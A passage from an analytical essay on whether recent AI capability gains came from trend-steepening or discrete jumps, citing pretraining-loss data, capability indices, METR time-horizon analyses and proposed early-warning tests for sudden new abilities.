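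In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that the slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, which would explain why each company's progress sped up once, by about the same factor. Many people instead credited Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research.

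The most striking break in trend in 2026 is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) compared the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same private code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

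A broad merger might look like this, but so might several more ordinary events. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. This account also explains why the loss kept falling quickly over several models, whereas a single merger should cause only one drop.

ECI and METR's own capability index show no break at the same time, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest a possible explanation: models also differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, so test scores can rise while the loss barely moves, or the reverse.

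Figures that Anthropic published in December show how far loss and test scores can diverge. The table uses the numbers in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and Anthropic's internal version of ECI. The two companies measure loss on different data, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
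| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

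Reinforcement learning could in principle merge skills. But in experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, it taught models to chain separate skills and to choose between separate methods. Either ability could raise test scores greatly without a merger. This is a plausible explanation of the gains in frontier models, but it has not been demonstrated, because the experiments used much smaller models and simpler tasks.

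Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. This is evidence that recent gains didn't come from the size of training runs alone. It provides little evidence about mergers, because "algorithmic progress" covers almost any improvement that doesn't come from more computation, and would include the gain if better data led a network to merge its skills.

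Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of better data and better model designs in small models. They trained combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. If particular data had triggered a reorganisation only in particular designs, adding the effects should have explained less of the variation. But the largest run used only 10¹⁹ operations, and the tests were easy.

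None of these explanations involves a merger, and no one could detect one from scores and release dates. Researchers could detect one with the damage and editing tests, but outsiders rarely get the checkpoints those tests require. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The lack of a confirmed merger in frontier models is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

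### Fast progress without a jump

Models can far exceed old forecasts without any discontinuity if the trend gets steeper. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the best ECI score would rise by 12 points in two years, but at 14 points a year it rises by 28. The extra 16 points equal more than two and a half years of progress at the old rate, though no single model made a sudden gain. A forecaster who checked the scores only every two years could easily mistake this steady rise for a jump.

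Steps between individual models look modest when measured in years of progress. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on ECI in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 three months later. At the older rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about a year instead of three months, so the discontinuity is about nine months of progress. The estimate is uncertain, because the step could be anywhere from 3 to 11 points given the margins of error on the two scores.

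The strongest model Anthropic was using internally in November 2026 scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. That is a large step by past standards, but it equals only about three months of progress at Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year, as shown in a graph that *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew from METR's assessment.

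The same graph shows how hard it can be to tell a jump from a change of slope. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, in 2026. According to dprkay, METR's analysis is evidence against a jump at that point followed by the same slope as before. But a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. With so few models, several combinations of jump and slope will fit.

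OpenAI's loss comes closest to a large discontinuity. It fell from 0.876 with GPT-4.5 to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra, about five years of progress at the old rate. But that fall took well over a year and several models. If gw is right about OpenAI's troubles with pretraining, the old rate was also unusually slow, which makes the later gain look larger when measured in years.

The way progress is measured can create apparent jumps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined METR's measure using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold rise, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement.

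Long-run trends in the time horizon are more reliable than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes the measure better suited to detecting a lasting acceleration than a single abrupt gain.

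### Warning signs

Pretraining loss is the simplest early warning available. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to pace AI development. According to 机器之心, he argues that loss can signal abilities that no test yet covers, and that a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can predict a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it does not account for the reinforcement learning stage.

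An average over all text would also hide a narrow merger. In the algebra example, the average loss fell by only 0.01, while the loss on the affected words halved. A developer who tracked the loss separately for hundreds of kinds of text would be much more likely to notice the merger. If several kinds improved between the same two checkpoints, the developer would have a reason to look inside the model.

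Measures of internal progress could give earlier notice. Nanda and colleagues could see the general rule forming long before their network's test results improved. Their network first memorised its answers, but *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar effect in networks that skip this stage and see each training example only once, as language models mostly do. These networks build up useful internal features while they still perform poorly, then suddenly master the task.

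It is hard to know which features to watch before the ability exists. Michaud and colleagues have a method that doesn't require knowing them in advance. For each prediction, they calculate how training would change the weights to improve it, then group predictions with similar changes. If a model used separate circuits for months and weekdays, predictions about each should fall into separate groups, and a merger might show up as the two groups becoming one at a later checkpoint.

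So far this is only a suggested use of the method. Michaud and colleagues applied it to 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model, and running it on anything larger takes a lot of compute. Most of their groups contained predictions of the same word, and the researchers call similar weight changes a crude sign of a similar mechanism. Two unrelated mechanisms that happened to use the same weights could also be mistaken for a merger.

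A developer could test for the new abilities directly, using families of tasks the model has not seen. One test could invent a planet with eleven named months, list them in the prompt, and ask which month comes six after a given one. Other families could use invented clocks, musical scales or seating plans that also wrap round. If a model began to solve all of them between two checkpoints, it might have formed a shared adder, and the developer could use the damage and editing tests to check whether it had.

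Such tests need partial credit and many attempts, because they can otherwise miss a weak ability. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average has only a 19% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but a 96% chance in 1,000. In Qu's experiment, reinforcement learning was able to build on Gemma's rare successes, so finding them beforehand would have been a useful warning.

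The tests can cover only families that someone thinks of. Few people would have put sums and journal citations in the same family before Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that Claude uses for both. Families also stop being unseen once they are in the training data of later models. Testing has to keep up with the models too, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities in AI research as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

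A test that detects a gain only after it happens can still be useful if the company has not yet released or used the model. Kaplan supports both independent evaluators inside AI companies and a waiting period before a company uses a stronger new model for AI research. Either would give testers time to look for abilities that appeared late in training.

The rate of false alarms is still unknown. For example, developers often lower the learning rate near the end of training, which can improve many skills at once without merging any. Most studies of internal progress began with networks that eventually made a sudden gain. To find out how often the same signs appear without a sudden gain following, researchers would have to choose their measures in advance and record every run.
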